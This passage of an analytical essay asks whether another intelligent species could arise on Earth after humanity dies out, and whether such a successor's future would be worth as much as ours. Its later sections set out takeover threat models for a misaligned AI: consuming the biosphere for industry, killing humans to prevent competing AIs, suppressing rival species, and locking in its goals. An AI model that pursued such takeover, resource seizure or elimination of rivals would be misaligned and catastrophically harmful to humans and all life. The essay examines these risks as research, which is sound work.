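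The formula also gives the average wait implied by each estimate. Over a billion-year window, a 60 per cent chance of failure implies an average wait of about 2 billion years, and Greenblatt's 20 per cent implies about 620 million. Harling's 70 and 95 per cent imply about 2.8 billion and 19.5 billion. All of these averages except Grilo's are much longer than any interval in the history of mammals.

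The Metaculus question closes on 1 January 3001, but no one will be able to score it. The condition in the question will not have been met if humans are still alive then, and if they have died out, nobody will be left to check and a successor would probably not have appeared yet. A good record on elections or new technology is some reason to trust a person's similar forecasts, because forecasters can see their mistakes and learn from them. No forecaster has ever had feedback on a question like this one, and there is no penalty for a careless answer. The 40 per cent is best read as a poll of about ninety people who are interested in such questions and may have thought about the arguments. It is useful evidence that confidence in either direction is far from universal.

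It is also unclear what the forecasters had in mind, because the question doesn't specify how humanity dies out. Someone who thinks AI is the most likely cause, and expects it to prevent a successor, will give a low answer even if they think evolution would easily produce one after a pandemic. If AI caused half of all extinctions and always prevented a successor, an overall chance of 40 per cent would mean an 80 per cent chance after the other half. One participant in a separate forum debate guessed that more than 90 per cent of extinction scenarios would involve AI agents or other conditions that would severely limit any new intelligent life. Someone with that view could hardly go above 10 per cent on the Metaculus question, even if they were optimistic about chimpanzees evolving into a successor.

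A single percentage also doesn't show how much the forecasters disagree. In a related question, *Drake's Equation 5th Parameter f_i*, Metaculus asks on what fraction of habitable planets with life intelligence evolves. The question is named after Frank Drake's formula for estimating the number of civilisations in the galaxy. In a copy from December 2024, with 163 forecasters, the median was about 1 planet in 4,100, but the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 1 in 135 million to 1 in 18. These figures don't contradict the 40 per cent, since a successor on Earth would inherit everything that evolved before the catastrophe. But people who differ by a factor of several million about whole planets are unlikely to agree closely about the last few steps to intelligence.

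Ord has given no figure. In the Big Think article he called possible re-evolution a kind of "safety net", but added that it is less likely than people imagine. How pessimistic that is depends on what he thinks they imagine. If he thinks they take re-evolution for granted, as the article nearly does, an estimate of 40 per cent would be much lower than theirs. His remark is hard to reconcile with Grilo's 1 in 2,000 chance of failure, but it fits almost any of the other estimates.

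## Would a successor's future be worth as much as ours, and could we improve it?

Even if a successor civilisation were certain to arise, it might not make up for human extinction. That would depend on how good its future was compared with ours and whether it survived long enough to have that future.

One reader of Harling's forum post imagined two people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about how valuable a successor's future would be. Alice thinks it would be as valuable as ours, and Bob thinks it would be only 10 per cent as valuable. Harling's made-up odds of a successor appearing are 30 per cent after a pathogen that kills only humans and 5 per cent after a large asteroid impact. On those odds, Alice should think that the pathogen destroys 70 per cent of the future's value and the asteroid 95 per cent. Bob should put the losses at 97 and 99.5 per cent, so he sees hardly any difference between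 the two disasters. Someone could also expect a successor to do nothing of value, or to do things that people ought to oppose, and in the second case its arrival would make extinction worse.

### What another species could replace

People who judge a future by the minds in it and how well their lives go, whatever their species, are naturally drawn to Alice's view. For them, extinction is bad mainly because it prevents a vast number of good lives. Knutzen (2023) calls this explanation "Opportunity Cost" in *Unfinished Business*. If this is the whole explanation, a successor whose members lived equally good lives in equal numbers would make up for everything except the people who died and the time lost before it arose.

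Some philosophers reject the assumption that adding happy people makes the world better. They share what John Broome calls the "intuition of neutrality", that adding them makes the world neither better nor worse. On this view, a billion happy successors would not compensate for human extinction, but the future human lives that extinction prevents would not count as a loss either. People who hold this view and still think extinction would be bad need a different reason, and a successor reduces the loss only if it can replace some of what they think would be lost.

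For the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, one reason to want humanity itself to survive is that people are attached to a particular form of life, with its own culture and history, and want it to continue. A successor could do almost nothing to preserve that form of life. Knutzen's reason is that humanity has important work to finish. He notes that our ancestors took roughly one million years to move from one type of stone tool to the next, while only a few centuries passed between the discovery of cells and the invention of gene editing. He finds it hard to believe that a species changing so fast has exhausted what its culture can achieve, and thinks it would be bad for human history to stop now.

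Knutzen separates this work from the demands of justice. If humans continue to exist, they ought to make sure that nobody goes hungry, but that is no reason for humans to continue. The chance to discover whether other intelligent beings exist in space might be such a reason. A successor could take over that search, since a species descended from baboons could also build radio telescopes and find aliens. Its physics and mathematics would presumably be much the same as ours. Its languages, music and stories would be different, and it would start again from stone tools instead of building on what earlier human generations had made. How much of the human project a successor could finish therefore depends on whether it matters that our descendants reach the goal, or only that someone does.

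### Would a successor want what we want?

A successor that reached space would have great power to shape the future, so its values would matter more than its abilities. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, compare the values of future beings with those we would hold after long and well-informed reflection. The two sets of values can be parallel (they agree), anti-parallel (future beings see value exactly where we would see harm), or orthogonal (future beings care about things to which we would be indifferent). Anti-parallel values are unlikely because there are so many other things to care about. But beings with orthogonal values could still do great harm as a side effect, for instance by creating conscious servants and ignoring their suffering.

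Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect our considered values to depend partly on human culture and the structure of the human brain, so they think our descendants would probably share more of those values than another species would. They therefore prefer that humans colonise space. They illustrate the consequences with two hypothetical people, Ana, who expects a human future in space to be bad, and Chris, who expects it to be good.

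Suppose Ana scores a human future at −10 and a successor's at −20, and a successor has a 40 per cent chance of arising after human extinction. Extinction then has an expected score of −8, so human survival is worse by only 2 points, rather than the 10 it would be if no successor could arise. If she scored the successor's future at −30, extinction would score −12 and she should want humans to survive. Chris scores a human future at +10. If he scores a successor's at +5, extinction scores +2 and survival is better by 8 points. If he scores it at −5, extinction scores −2 and survival is better by 12. The possibility of a successor therefore pushes Ana towards preventing extinction, but could push Chris either way.

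The argument about Ana works only if her reasons for pessimism apply to other species too. If she thinks powerful beings generally neglect weaker ones, she has no reason to expect better of a successor. But if she is pessimistic because of factory farming, her reason may not apply to a species descended from elephants, which might never raise animals for meat.

Much of the disagreement between Alice and Bob depends on whether other intelligent species would reach the same moral conclusions as humans. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a successor might discover those truths as it would rediscover arithmetic. Anti-realists deny that there are such truths, and many trace morality to attitudes that evolution and culture have given us. On that view, a successor with a different history might have very different attitudes without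 being mistaken.

Neither moral realism nor anti-realism settles whether a successor's future would be worth as much as ours. A successor could recognise a moral truth and ignore it, just as some people think factory farming is wrong but buy its products anyway. Anti-realists have to consider how much human values will change. In a forum debate about aliens, one participant argued that if values are arbitrary, even our own descendants would be very unlikely to keep anything like ours for billions of years. Another replied that a 20 per cent chance that the right values are peculiar to humans is enough to favour a human future, other things being equal. That is correct, but it favours humans only slightly. If a successor has an 80 per cent chance of sharing those values, and its future would be worthless otherwise, that future is worth 80 per cent of a human one on average.

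### What evolution might give any social species

A species can build a technological civilisation only if its members learn from one another and cooperate on a large scale. Its young would probably depend on adults for years, and its adults would need ways to reward helpers and punish cheats. Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe human altruism as an evolutionary shortcut. Our ancestors lived in small groups of relatives, where helping others often spread one's own genes, so evolution favoured people who enjoyed helping for its own sake. Other social animals have faced similar conditions. A civilisation descended from another species would presumably love its own young in a way we would recognise.

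Evolution also favours hostility between groups. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs. In 2014 Michael Wilson and colleagues collected 152 known or suspected killings of chimpanzees by other chimpanzees, and most of the attackers came from neighbouring communities. They found only one suspected killing by bonobos, whose lineage split from that of chimpanzees less than 3 million years ago. Related species with much the same brain can treat one another very differently, and a successor might come from either kind. Its history would matter as well as its biology. Human societies kept slaves for thousands of years, and most of them abolished slavery within about two centuries, too quickly for genetic change to explain it.

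A successor descended from social mammals would probably understand affection, fairness and grief, and would almost certainly be conscious, which is far from certain for a civilisation run by AI. Bob's 10 per cent therefore looks low to anyone whose main concern is welfare, though the evidence doesn't support Alice's 100. The right figure may also depend on what caused the extinction. Harling, replying to the reader who invented Alice and Bob, assumed that a successor would be equally likely to share human values whatever the cause. But a successor descended from chimpanzees that survived a pathogen would be much closer to us than one descended from shrews, lizards or birds that survived an asteroid.

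### Could we be worse than what replaces us?

A successor's future could be better or worse than ours. If it were better, human extinction might not be a loss. On a purely impartial view, if a successor has a 40 per cent chance of arising, its future would have to be at least 2.5 times as good as ours for extinction to break even, before counting the billions of deaths. There is little evidence that a successor's future would be that much better.

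People who expect the human future to be bad may see human extinction as neutral or good even if no successor evolves. Some think that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, and that spreading through space would multiply the number of beings who can suffer. Others point to the harm humans do to one another and to animals. The essay *Why I want humanity to survive* answers that wild animals greatly outnumber captive ones and will go on eating each other alive for perhaps another billion years unless somebody intervenes. That is a reason to want a civilisation that might help them. A kind successor would do as well as a kind humanity, but the animals would have to wait millions of years for it.

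Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, discussed the choice in a podcast interview (Wiblin and Harris, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, 2019). He used lizards to stand for whatever large animals might survive us. Their descendants would want very different things than we do, he said, but he would be "pretty happy for the lizards", and he would rather let them take over than run a significant risk of extinction. He said that one of the most important open problems in philosophy is which other value systems we should be happy to have replace ours. His own answer is much closer to Alice's than to Bob's.

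### Would a successor survive its own inventions?

A successor with good values would still have to survive the dangers that may kill us. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by 2100. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent in every century, a civilisation would have an 11 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and about 2 chances in 10 billion of lasting ten thousand. To have a long future, humans or their successors would have to reduce the risk and keep it low.

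If humans caused their own extinction, a successor's prospects would look worse, because our failure would be evidence that surviving one's own technology is hard. Suppose we think the chance that any civilisation survives its own technology is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 90 per cent. Before we know how humanity fared, our estimate for a typical civilisation is 50 per cent. If an engineered pathogen then wiped us out, the pessimistic view would become nine times as likely as the optimistic one, and our estimate for a successor would fall to 18 per cent. An asteroid impact would not be evidence about surviving technology, so the estimate would stay at 50 per cent. A deliberately designed disease is the disaster most likely to leave a successor closely related to us, but it would also give reason to doubt how long that successor would last.

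A later species could succeed even if humans failed. Descendants of bonobos might fight fewer wars than we have. A species that evolved hundreds of millions of years from now would also find less of the uranium needed for nuclear weapons, which might slow its efforts to build them a little. But a successor that developed modern biology could engineer pathogens, and one that built computers could lose control of an AI. Unlike us, a successor might have advice left by an earlier civilisation.

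### Christiano's estimate

In *Sending a message to the future*, Christiano (2018) proposed leaving carefully chosen messages for a later civilisation on Earth. He roughly estimated that a programme costing about $10 million could reduce the badness of extinctions not caused by AI by about 1/300.

In the interview, host Robert Wiblin recalled that Christiano thought such a message might raise a successor's chance of survival by one percentage point. To get from that 1/100 to 1/300, the other inputs must multiply to about one-third. These include at least the chance that a successor arises and the value of its future relative to a human one. The table shows one possible way to split the one-third between them, but only their product follows from Christiano's figures.

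| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the successor's chance of survival | 1 percentage point | Wiblin's recollection of the proposal |
| Chance that a successor arises | 50 per cent | Illustrative |
| Worth of its future compared with ours | Two-thirds | Illustrative |
| Share of the loss that the message makes good | 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.67, or about 1/300 | Matches Christiano's total |

The result is sensitive to every row. With the Metaculus forecasters' 40 per cent chance of a successor, Alice would get 1/250 and Bob 1/2,500. If the one percentage point applies only when the successor finds and understands the message, and the chance of that is one in ten, both results fall by a further factor of ten.

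Making these extinctions 1/300 less bad is worth as much as preventing 1 in 300 of them. If the chance of a non-AI extinction this century is 1 per cent, the programme does as much good as reducing that chance by 0.0033 percentage points. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, it does a tenth as much good. Christiano told Wiblin that after talking to people about storage and landmarks, he thought $100 million was a more realistic cost, which makes the programme a tenth as cost-effective. He expected most of the money to go on a landmark that a later species would notice. He also said that anyone able to work on the risks from AI could probably do more good that way.

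His estimate reasonably leaves out AI, because the message needs a reader and in the interview he was interested in cases where humans die out without leaving AIs with very different values in their place. He also thought that most disasters that could now kill every human would destroy much of the living world too, and suggested some kinds of bioterrorism as a possible exception. He considered it far more likely that humanity would survive and steer the future in a bad direction, which a buried message would not fix. The proposal therefore addresses a small part of the risk, although it may be cheap for what it offers.

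### Making a message last

Christiano found that almost every landmark he considered would fail to last, although he had assumed that a durable one would be easy to find. Over hundreds of millions of years, sediment buries some parts of Earth's surface and erosion strips others away, so even a huge rock would vanish. Schmidt and Frank are similarly pessimistic about finding the artefacts of a lost civilisation. The most promising suggestion Christiano had heard was to place the message at a large magnetic anomaly in Russia, which a new civilisation would probably discover early and which continental drift is unlikely to disturb. Wiblin mentioned another of Christiano's ideas, which was to bury thousands of copies, each with a map of all the others.

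Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon*, propose storing an archive on the Moon for a non-human civilisation, which they expect to appear on Earth in about 100 million years. The Moon has no weather or moving plates, and tiny meteorites erode its surface by only 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres per million years, or 2 to 4 centimetres over 100 million years. Larger meteorites are more dangerous. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that one of about a kilogram should hit any given 10-by-10-metre square roughly once every 25 million years, so an archive on the surface would probably not last. They think a small capsule buried several metres down would.

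The archive would hold human DNA as well as data, in the hope that the successor would bring humans back. Biological samples would need to be kept below about −196°C. At that temperature, chemical decay would do less damage in 100 million years than in a minute at body heat. Some craters near the Moon's poles never get sunlight and are cold enough, although natural radioactivity in the tissue would still damage it. Data are easier to keep. Engineers have engraved tungsten patterns in silicon nitride, a hard ceramic, and heating tests suggest that these would survive for at least a million years at room temperature. Such figures are extrapolations, because nobody has observed any storage medium for even 10,000 years.

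A cheap version would add discs to spacecraft already going to the Moon. One company was quoting £1.2 million per kilogram, so a 20-gram disc would cost about £24,000 to deliver. A purpose-built lander that could drill would cost about a billion dollars. The Arch Mission, a foundation that sends libraries into space, put about 30 million pages of text and images on the Israeli lander Beresheet, which crashed on the Moon in 2019.

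Turchin and Denkenberger call the arrangement an "acausal" deal, meaning that the two sides can't negotiate and each has to guess what the other will do. Humans supply useful knowledge, and the successor recreates their species in return, though Turchin and Denkenberger accept that it could simply take the knowledge. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that recreated humans would be few, powerless and perhaps the subjects of experiments. A supporter replied that if a successor had settled a whole galaxy and gave humans one ten-thousandth of it, they would have about 10 million stars. If the successor restored human culture as well as human bodies, people could also resume the work that Knutzen thinks extinction would leave undone. But the successor would have to raise the first children using recordings of how humans live, and would need a strong reason to take the trouble.

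### Finding it, reading it and misusing it

Turchin and Denkenberger suggest marking an archive on the Moon with craters in an obviously artificial pattern, such as an arrow made of at least ten dots, so that a successor would know where to look. Each crater would have to be about 500 metres across to be visible from Earth through a one-metre telescope, and making one would take a nuclear explosion or a projectile weighing thousands of tonnes. Craters 5 to 10 metres across would need only one-tonne projectiles, but a successor would probably notice them only after it had begun to explore space.

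The successor would then have to understand the message. According to Science News' *Dear Future Earthlings*, people tens of thousands of years from now may struggle to interpret even messages written for them. A nonhuman successor could find it harder. Experts drafted a warning for a US nuclear waste burial site that includes the line "This place is not a place of honor", but Wiblin thought later people would assume the site was religious and dig.

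Christiano answered that an archive could hold far more than a sign. It might explain 10,000 concepts, with 100 pictures, 100 sentences and 100 attempted definitions for each, and use every method of teaching a language that anyone could think of. Unlike the scraps from which scholars decipher lost scripts, the message would be written for strangers to understand. A civilisation that found it would probably make reading it a top priority. Christiano admitted that humans find such puzzles easy partly because they share so many concepts with one another. Pictures would help a successor with good eyesight, but might baffle one that relied mainly on smell or echoes.

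He expected technology to be easier to explain than philosophy, since a steam engine is easier to draw than justice. But the knowledge that a successor could most easily decode includes the knowledge most likely to hurt it. Christiano and Wiblin proposed including good windmills and solar panels, and advice on keeping the peace between states, but no instructions for nuclear weapons. They would also warn the successor about AI, since it might not yet be thinking about the problem. Choosing what to include is difficult, though. A warning about engineered viruses reveals that they are possible, and Turchin and Denkenberger want the archive to record how humanity died, which might show a successor how to cause its own extinction. Even harmless technology could speed up a successor's development and leave it less time to build institutions that can handle dangerous technology. The first nation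 to read the archive might also keep it secret and use it against the others.

The estimate of one percentage point therefore has to be net of possible harm. Suppose a message would raise the successor's chance of survival by 5 points if it helped and lower it by 5 if it did harm. The expected gain is one point if the message is 60 per cent likely to help. At 50 per cent the gain disappears, and below that the sender would do better to leave no message.

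Putting the archive on the Moon reduces this danger, because a species that can land there will already have powerful rockets and probably nuclear physics. Humans reached the Moon 24 years after first using atomic bombs and a few years before they began to splice genes. A lunar archive would have reached us too late to help with nuclear weapons, but in time for engineered pathogens and AI. A message buried at the magnetic anomaly might have reached us generations earlier, when it could have changed more of our history, for better or worse.

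## Why would an AI in control keep another intelligent species from arising?

Harling thought that an AI which had killed everyone would put an end to any successor too, but he didn't say why. Other writers on AI risk describe two ways this could happen. An AI's industry might take the sunlight, land, water and minerals that living things need, even if the AI had no hostility towards them. Or the AI might leave the forests alone but stop any species that began to look like a competitor.

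### Taking what living things need

In *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, plex (2024) responded to people who take comfort in the thought that nature would outlive us. "Plex" is a pseudonym, and the text came from AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about the dangers of AI. "Misaligned" means the same as Harling's "unaligned".

plex starts with the disasters in which the comfort is justified. After a nuclear war or runaway warming, plants could spread back over the ruins because sunlight, water and soil would still be there for them. But a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would also still be there after it had killed everyone. It would draw on the same sunlight and atoms as plants and animals, and it would be much better at getting them. Humans have already squeezed other species in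 this way. plex cites a figure of nearly 90 per cent for the share of plant growth on land that people directly influence.

plex argues that almost any goal requires matter and energy, and that many goals have no upper limit. An AI with a limitless goal would not stop at Earth's surface, because millions of tonnes of rock lie under every square metre. It could strip-mine the planet with self-replicating factories, launch the material into space and build structures there to collect much of the sun's output. plex concludes that Earth and all biological life would probably be gone. A footnote allows for exceptions, such as an AI that happened to value nature.

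The argument is weakest where it moves from an AI needing some resources to an AI taking all of them. An AI that needed a fixed amount of energy could get it from a few deserts and leave the rainforests standing. The forests are in danger if more resources would always serve the AI's goal better, and plex claims this only for "many" goals, not for almost all. The AI might never dismantle the whole planet, since most of Earth is iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium, and an industry might run short of scarcer elements long before it had used up the rock. But animals could still be lost, because they live in a thin layer at the surface, where the industry would begin.

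In April 2026 the AISafety.info page *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI* still made the argument in nearly the same words as in 2024. A companion page, *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, applies it to people in remote places whom the AI had no interest in killing. Nuclear explosions are limited by their radius and pandemics by immunity, but an industry can keep growing until it runs out of matter and energy, and as it grows it might cover Earth's surface with factories or overheat it.

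Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI researchers who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), take the same view. On the book's website, under *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that the most likely outcome is that the AI "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end". Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that people would "tend to die as a side effect". Under *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, they also doubt that an AI would acquire anything like the human wish to conserve nature. These restatements add no evidence about how large an AI's industry would become or how soon, which depends on engineering and physics and can be estimated roughly.

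### Twelve or thirteen doublings

People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. Earth absorbs sunlight at about 120,000 terawatts, which is 6,000 times as much, so energy use would match absorbed sunlight after 12 or 13 doublings.

Converting energy always produces waste heat, and *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) examines what that heat would do to an Earth-like planet whose energy use kept growing exponentially. Heat from fusion, nuclear reactors or sunlight beamed down from space adds to what the sun already supplies. A planet sheds heat by radiating it, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If its industry released as much heat as the planet absorbs from the sun, the planet would have to radiate twice as much, so its absolute temperature would have to rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. Earth's average surface temperature would go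 from about 288 kelvin (15°C) to about 342 kelvin (69°C), even without the extra warming from water vapour.

Large animals would be at risk well before then. An industry that released a tenth as much heat as Earth absorbs from the sun would warm the planet roughly as much as the sun's brightening will over a billion years. Energy use would reach that level after about nine doublings from today's level, and rock weathering would respond far too slowly to counter the warming.

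Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they take up land. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, the physicist Damon Binder calculates that panels covering all of Earth's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, only 8.4 doublings above the 18 terawatts he gives for today.

Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* (2026) estimates how fast such an industry might grow. He used US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and added the equipment each needs and how fast it wears out. He then assumed that robots and computers replaced all human labour, and calculated how fast the economy could grow if all its output went into expanding it. With no other improvement in technology, the economy would double in about a year, or about two years if people consumed part of the output.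 The one-year figure better fits an AI that had killed everyone, since there would be no human consumers.

In Part 4 of the series, Binder examines how quickly solar power could reproduce itself if engineers designed it for speed. Panels built to last one year instead of 25 would need far less material, and he finds that they would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make them. When he includes factories and transport delays, the shortest doubling time is between ten days and a month.

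The table applies these rates to today's energy use, assuming that energy use grows at the same rate as the economy. For comparison, the first row uses the growth rate in Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*, which extends the present trend of roughly a tenfold rise per century.

| Growth | Doubling time | Time until panels could cover all land | Time until energy use equals absorbed sunlight |
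|---|---|---|---|
| Present trend | 30 years | 250 years | 380 years |
| Automated economy, some output consumed | 2 years | 17 years | 25 years |
| Automated economy, all output reinvested | 1 year | 8 years | 13 years |
| Fastest solar build-out | 10 days to a month | 3 to 8 months | The panels run out of land first |

The bottom row is a limit on how fast energy supply could grow, not a forecast for a whole economy. Binder thinks robots and computer chips, which have long supply chains, might hold growth back more than energy would, and one reader of part 1 expected chip production to be the main bottleneck. Today's economy would also need several years to shift from services towards mines and heavy industry. Minerals are another limit. By Binder's figures, covering all land with his panels would take 5.3 billion tonnes of copper. Known resources are 1.5 billion tonnes, enough for little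 more than a quarter of the land without substitutes or poorer ores.

These problems change the dates but not the conclusion. If energy use doubled every ten years, it would still equal the sunlight Earth absorbs in about 125 years, and if it doubled every century, in about 1,250. Animals would evolve very little in either period. What happens to them depends much more on whether the industry keeps growing on Earth than on how fast it grows.

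An AI might move its industry into space before Earth became too hot for its own machines. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that this would not protect the planet. In his scenario, the AI builds a Dyson shell, a layer of collectors that surrounds the sun and captures its light. Earth receives only about 1 part in 2.2 billion of that light, so the AI would lose almost no energy by leaving a gap for it. Yudkowsky compares asking the AI for this gap to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, which he could easily afford but has no reason to pay.

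The gap would also have to follow Earth around its orbit. Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, calculates that an opening along the whole orbit would give up about 1 part in 25,000 of the sun's light, roughly 100,000 times as much as a gap the size of Earth. A small moving gap loses less light but needs constant upkeep, because collectors fail and drift. A swarm of collectors designed to spare Earth could therefore end up darkening it if the AI stopped caring enough to maintain the gap. Photosynthesis would then stop at once, and most of the land would freeze within months.

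### Stopping a rival early

An AI with a modest goal, or one that prefers to build elsewhere, might never fill the planet. Grilo was very optimistic about re-evolution after an asteroid impact, but he wrote that a rogue AI "would not allow another species to take control". He gave no further argument, though other writers have made one about humans. According to a footnote in *But why would the AI kill us?*, killing people would be much easier than watching them closely enough to catch anyone building a competing superintelligence, since clever people would try to evade the surveillance.

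Wild animals don't present the same problem. Baboons would not know they were being watched, and evolution would give the AI a very long warning. *Homo sapiens* existed for about 300,000 years before the first steam engines. If an AI had inspected Earth once every 10,000 years, it would have seen our species about 30 times before industry began, and people with fires and spears could not have hidden from it. The AI therefore has little reason to exterminate animals in advance, but it could easily stop one species later. It could do so without killing the species, by confining it to an island or destroying every furnace it built. Either method would prevent a new civilisation as completely as extermination, because a species that never got past stone tools could live for millions of years without founding one.

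It is less clear whether the AI would bother to intervene. An AI with factories across the solar system would have nothing to fear from a species that had just learned to make steel. The greater danger is that the species might build its own AI. Humans went from the first electronic computers to systems that can write software in about 80 years, a very short time for an AI that plans over millions of years. Intervening early would take few resources, so even a slight concern might be enough to make the AI act.

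If the AI killed humans because they might have switched it off or built a competitor, it would have the same reason to stop any later species that could do either. If humans died as a by-product of its industry, it might not care about rivals, but the industry would probably have killed most other large animals too.

### How long would control have to last?

Suppression leaves the animals alive, so the AI has to keep it up for as long as they could still produce a successor. The constant-chance formula used earlier for re-evolution can show how long that is. Suppose that control is equally likely to end in any year, lasts *L* years on average and leaves the animals unharmed. Once it ends, a successor takes *m* years on average to arise. With *a* = 1/*L*, *b* = 1/*m* and a habitable window of *W* years,

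P(no successor) = (*b* e^(−*aW*) − *a* e^(−*bW*)) / (*b* − *a*).

The table uses a window of a billion years and an average wait of 620 million years, the wait implied by Greenblatt's first estimate.

| Average length of the AI's control | Chance that a successor arises |
|---|---|
| No AI | 80 per cent |
| 10 million years | 80 per cent |
| 100 million years | 76 per cent |
| 1 billion years | 36 per cent |
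| 10 billion years | 5 per cent |

If AI control lasted 10 million years, longer than the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, it would delay another intelligent species but make almost no difference to the odds that one eventually evolved. To prevent one by suppression alone, the AI or its replacements would have to stay in control for about as long as Earth remains habitable.

### Keeping one goal for a billion years

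Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that this is technically possible. They claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would allow someone to preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those goals competently for "at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years". A few million years would hardly affect a successor's chances, but a trillion years is a thousand times as long as the habitable window.

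Much of the case for preserving the goals rests on digital error correction. People forget and misread, and a document that scribes copy by hand gathers mistakes. A computer can store many identical copies, compare them regularly and replace any that disagree with the majority. Suppose it keeps 21 copies of a file, and each stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong in a year. A bit is lost for good only if at least 11 of the 21 copies fail in the same year, which has a probability of about

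352,716 × (1/1,000)¹¹ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸,

where 352,716 is the number of ways to choose 11 copies from 21. For a file of a trillion bits, the chance of even one permanent error in a billion years is about 1 in 3 million. With a single copy, most of the file would be corrupt within a few thousand years.

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If one software fault, one saboteur or one war reached all 21, the extra copies would not help. The machinery that compares the copies also has to keep working, as do the power stations and chip factories that support it. Spreading the copies across several planets would protect them from most natural disasters, but not from a fault they all share.

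### Drift, conflict and breakdown

Goals are also harder to preserve than files. Error correction might be nearly enough to preserve an AI's goals if the AI kept them in a separate file that it consulted but never changed. Nobody can point to such a file in today's AI systems. Whatever goals they have are spread through billions of numbers that also hold their knowledge, so new learning could change the goals as well.

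To keep its values from changing, an AI could keep a frozen copy of its original self and have it check each new version. The copy would still have to judge situations it had never met, and it would depend on newer and possibly cleverer systems to describe them. Finnveden and colleagues mention the extreme safeguard of banning any reasoning that might change the AI's values, even if that halts progress in philosophy. The ban might also hold back technology, since new inventions raise questions about how to use them, but an AI with no rivals could perhaps accept that.

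Value drift is a serious objection to the claim that an AI could pursue exactly the same goal for a billion years, but a weaker objection to the claim that it would keep another intelligent species from arising. The AI's goals could change a hundred times, and such a species would still have no chance if each new set of goals gave the AI a reason to use up the planet or remove competitors. Drift would have to produce an AI that tolerated another intelligent species for long enough for the species to evolve and become able to protect itself.

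Internal conflict could also break up the AI's control. Copies of the same system might come to want different things, particularly if messages between them took hours to arrive even at the speed of light. But a war between AIs could kill the animals, and the winner would still be an AI. Rivalry would also push each side to expand. In Forethought's podcast interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder discusses why competition makes it hard for anyone to stick to slow growth. If several AIs shared the solar system, one that left Earth's land and minerals alone would risk falling behind one that used them. Conflict therefore makes lasting suppression less likely, but raises the chance that industry will destroy the biosphere.

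A successor species would benefit most if the AI broke down, because that could leave Earth with no AI at all. An AI that took over early might kill the people who ran its power stations before it could run them itself. A total collapse would be much less likely once robots could rebuild all of the industry, including themselves. But nobody has seen a machine run for even a thousand years, so claims about millions of years are extrapolations.

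Living things have repaired and copied themselves for about 4 billion years, which suggests that an industry could in principle last that long. But evolution has changed nearly every lineage beyond recognition in that time. If an industry made occasional errors when copying itself, natural selection would favour the machines that spread fastest, even if their builders had wanted something else. Error correction might prevent this, but without it the industry would be more likely to take over land than to give any up.

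### When the animals are already gone

These doubts about persistence would not matter if the AI destroyed the biosphere early. If its industry grew at Binder's one-year doubling time, it could make Earth uninhabitable for large animals within a few decades, including the years needed to rebuild the economy for growth. If the AI then broke down completely in the following century, the heat would fade, and forests might even grow back from buried seeds or roots if any had survived. But no extinct animal would return, and evolution would have to start from whatever was left.

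How much this would reduce the chance of another intelligent species depends on how far the industry had spread. If small mammals survived in a few refuges, evolution would have to repeat what it did after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, which took 66 million years. If industry had killed everything on land but left fish in the sea, animals would have to colonise the land again, and the path from the first land animals to humans took about 400 million years. That would fit within the time Earth remains habitable, but only barely if the shorter estimates are right. If only microbes survived, another intelligent species would be extremely unlikely, because the oxygen would probably run out before large animals evolved.

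## Which AI catastrophes would leave the possibility open?

An AI would prevent a successor civilisation if it stayed in control for about as long as Earth remains habitable, or if its industry killed the animals from which a successor could descend. Several kinds of AI catastrophe would involve neither. The AI might protect nature or keep some people alive. It might break down soon after killing everyone, or leave for space. People might also use AI to do the killing themselves, without any AI taking control.

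### An AI that spares nature

In the comments under the 2024 forum post arguing that a misaligned superintelligence would consume the biosphere, plex estimated that nature would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving if an AI killed every human. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who had objected to the post's confidence, guessed about 1 per cent, mostly to allow for being wrong about how such an AI would behave. He put nature's chances in the tens of per cent if the AI killed most humans but not all.

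His two figures differ so much because an AI that cares even slightly about living things would probably keep some people as well as some forests. Suppose that nature survives in 300 of 1,000 takeovers that kill most or all of humanity, and that the AI keeps some people alive in 290 of those 300. Everyone dies in the other 10 and in the 700 where nature is destroyed. Nature then survives in 30 per cent of all these takeovers, but in only 10 of the 710 that kill everyone, or 1.4 per cent.

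Cotton-Barratt described how an AI might kill all humans but preserve forests and animals. It might be strong enough to kill everyone but too weak to seize power reliably while people were alive to resist. Animals would pose much less of a threat, so it could leave them alone. He thought a wish to conserve nature might be a fairly simple goal to give an AI, and preserving Earth would take up only a tiny part of the resources it could expect to own.

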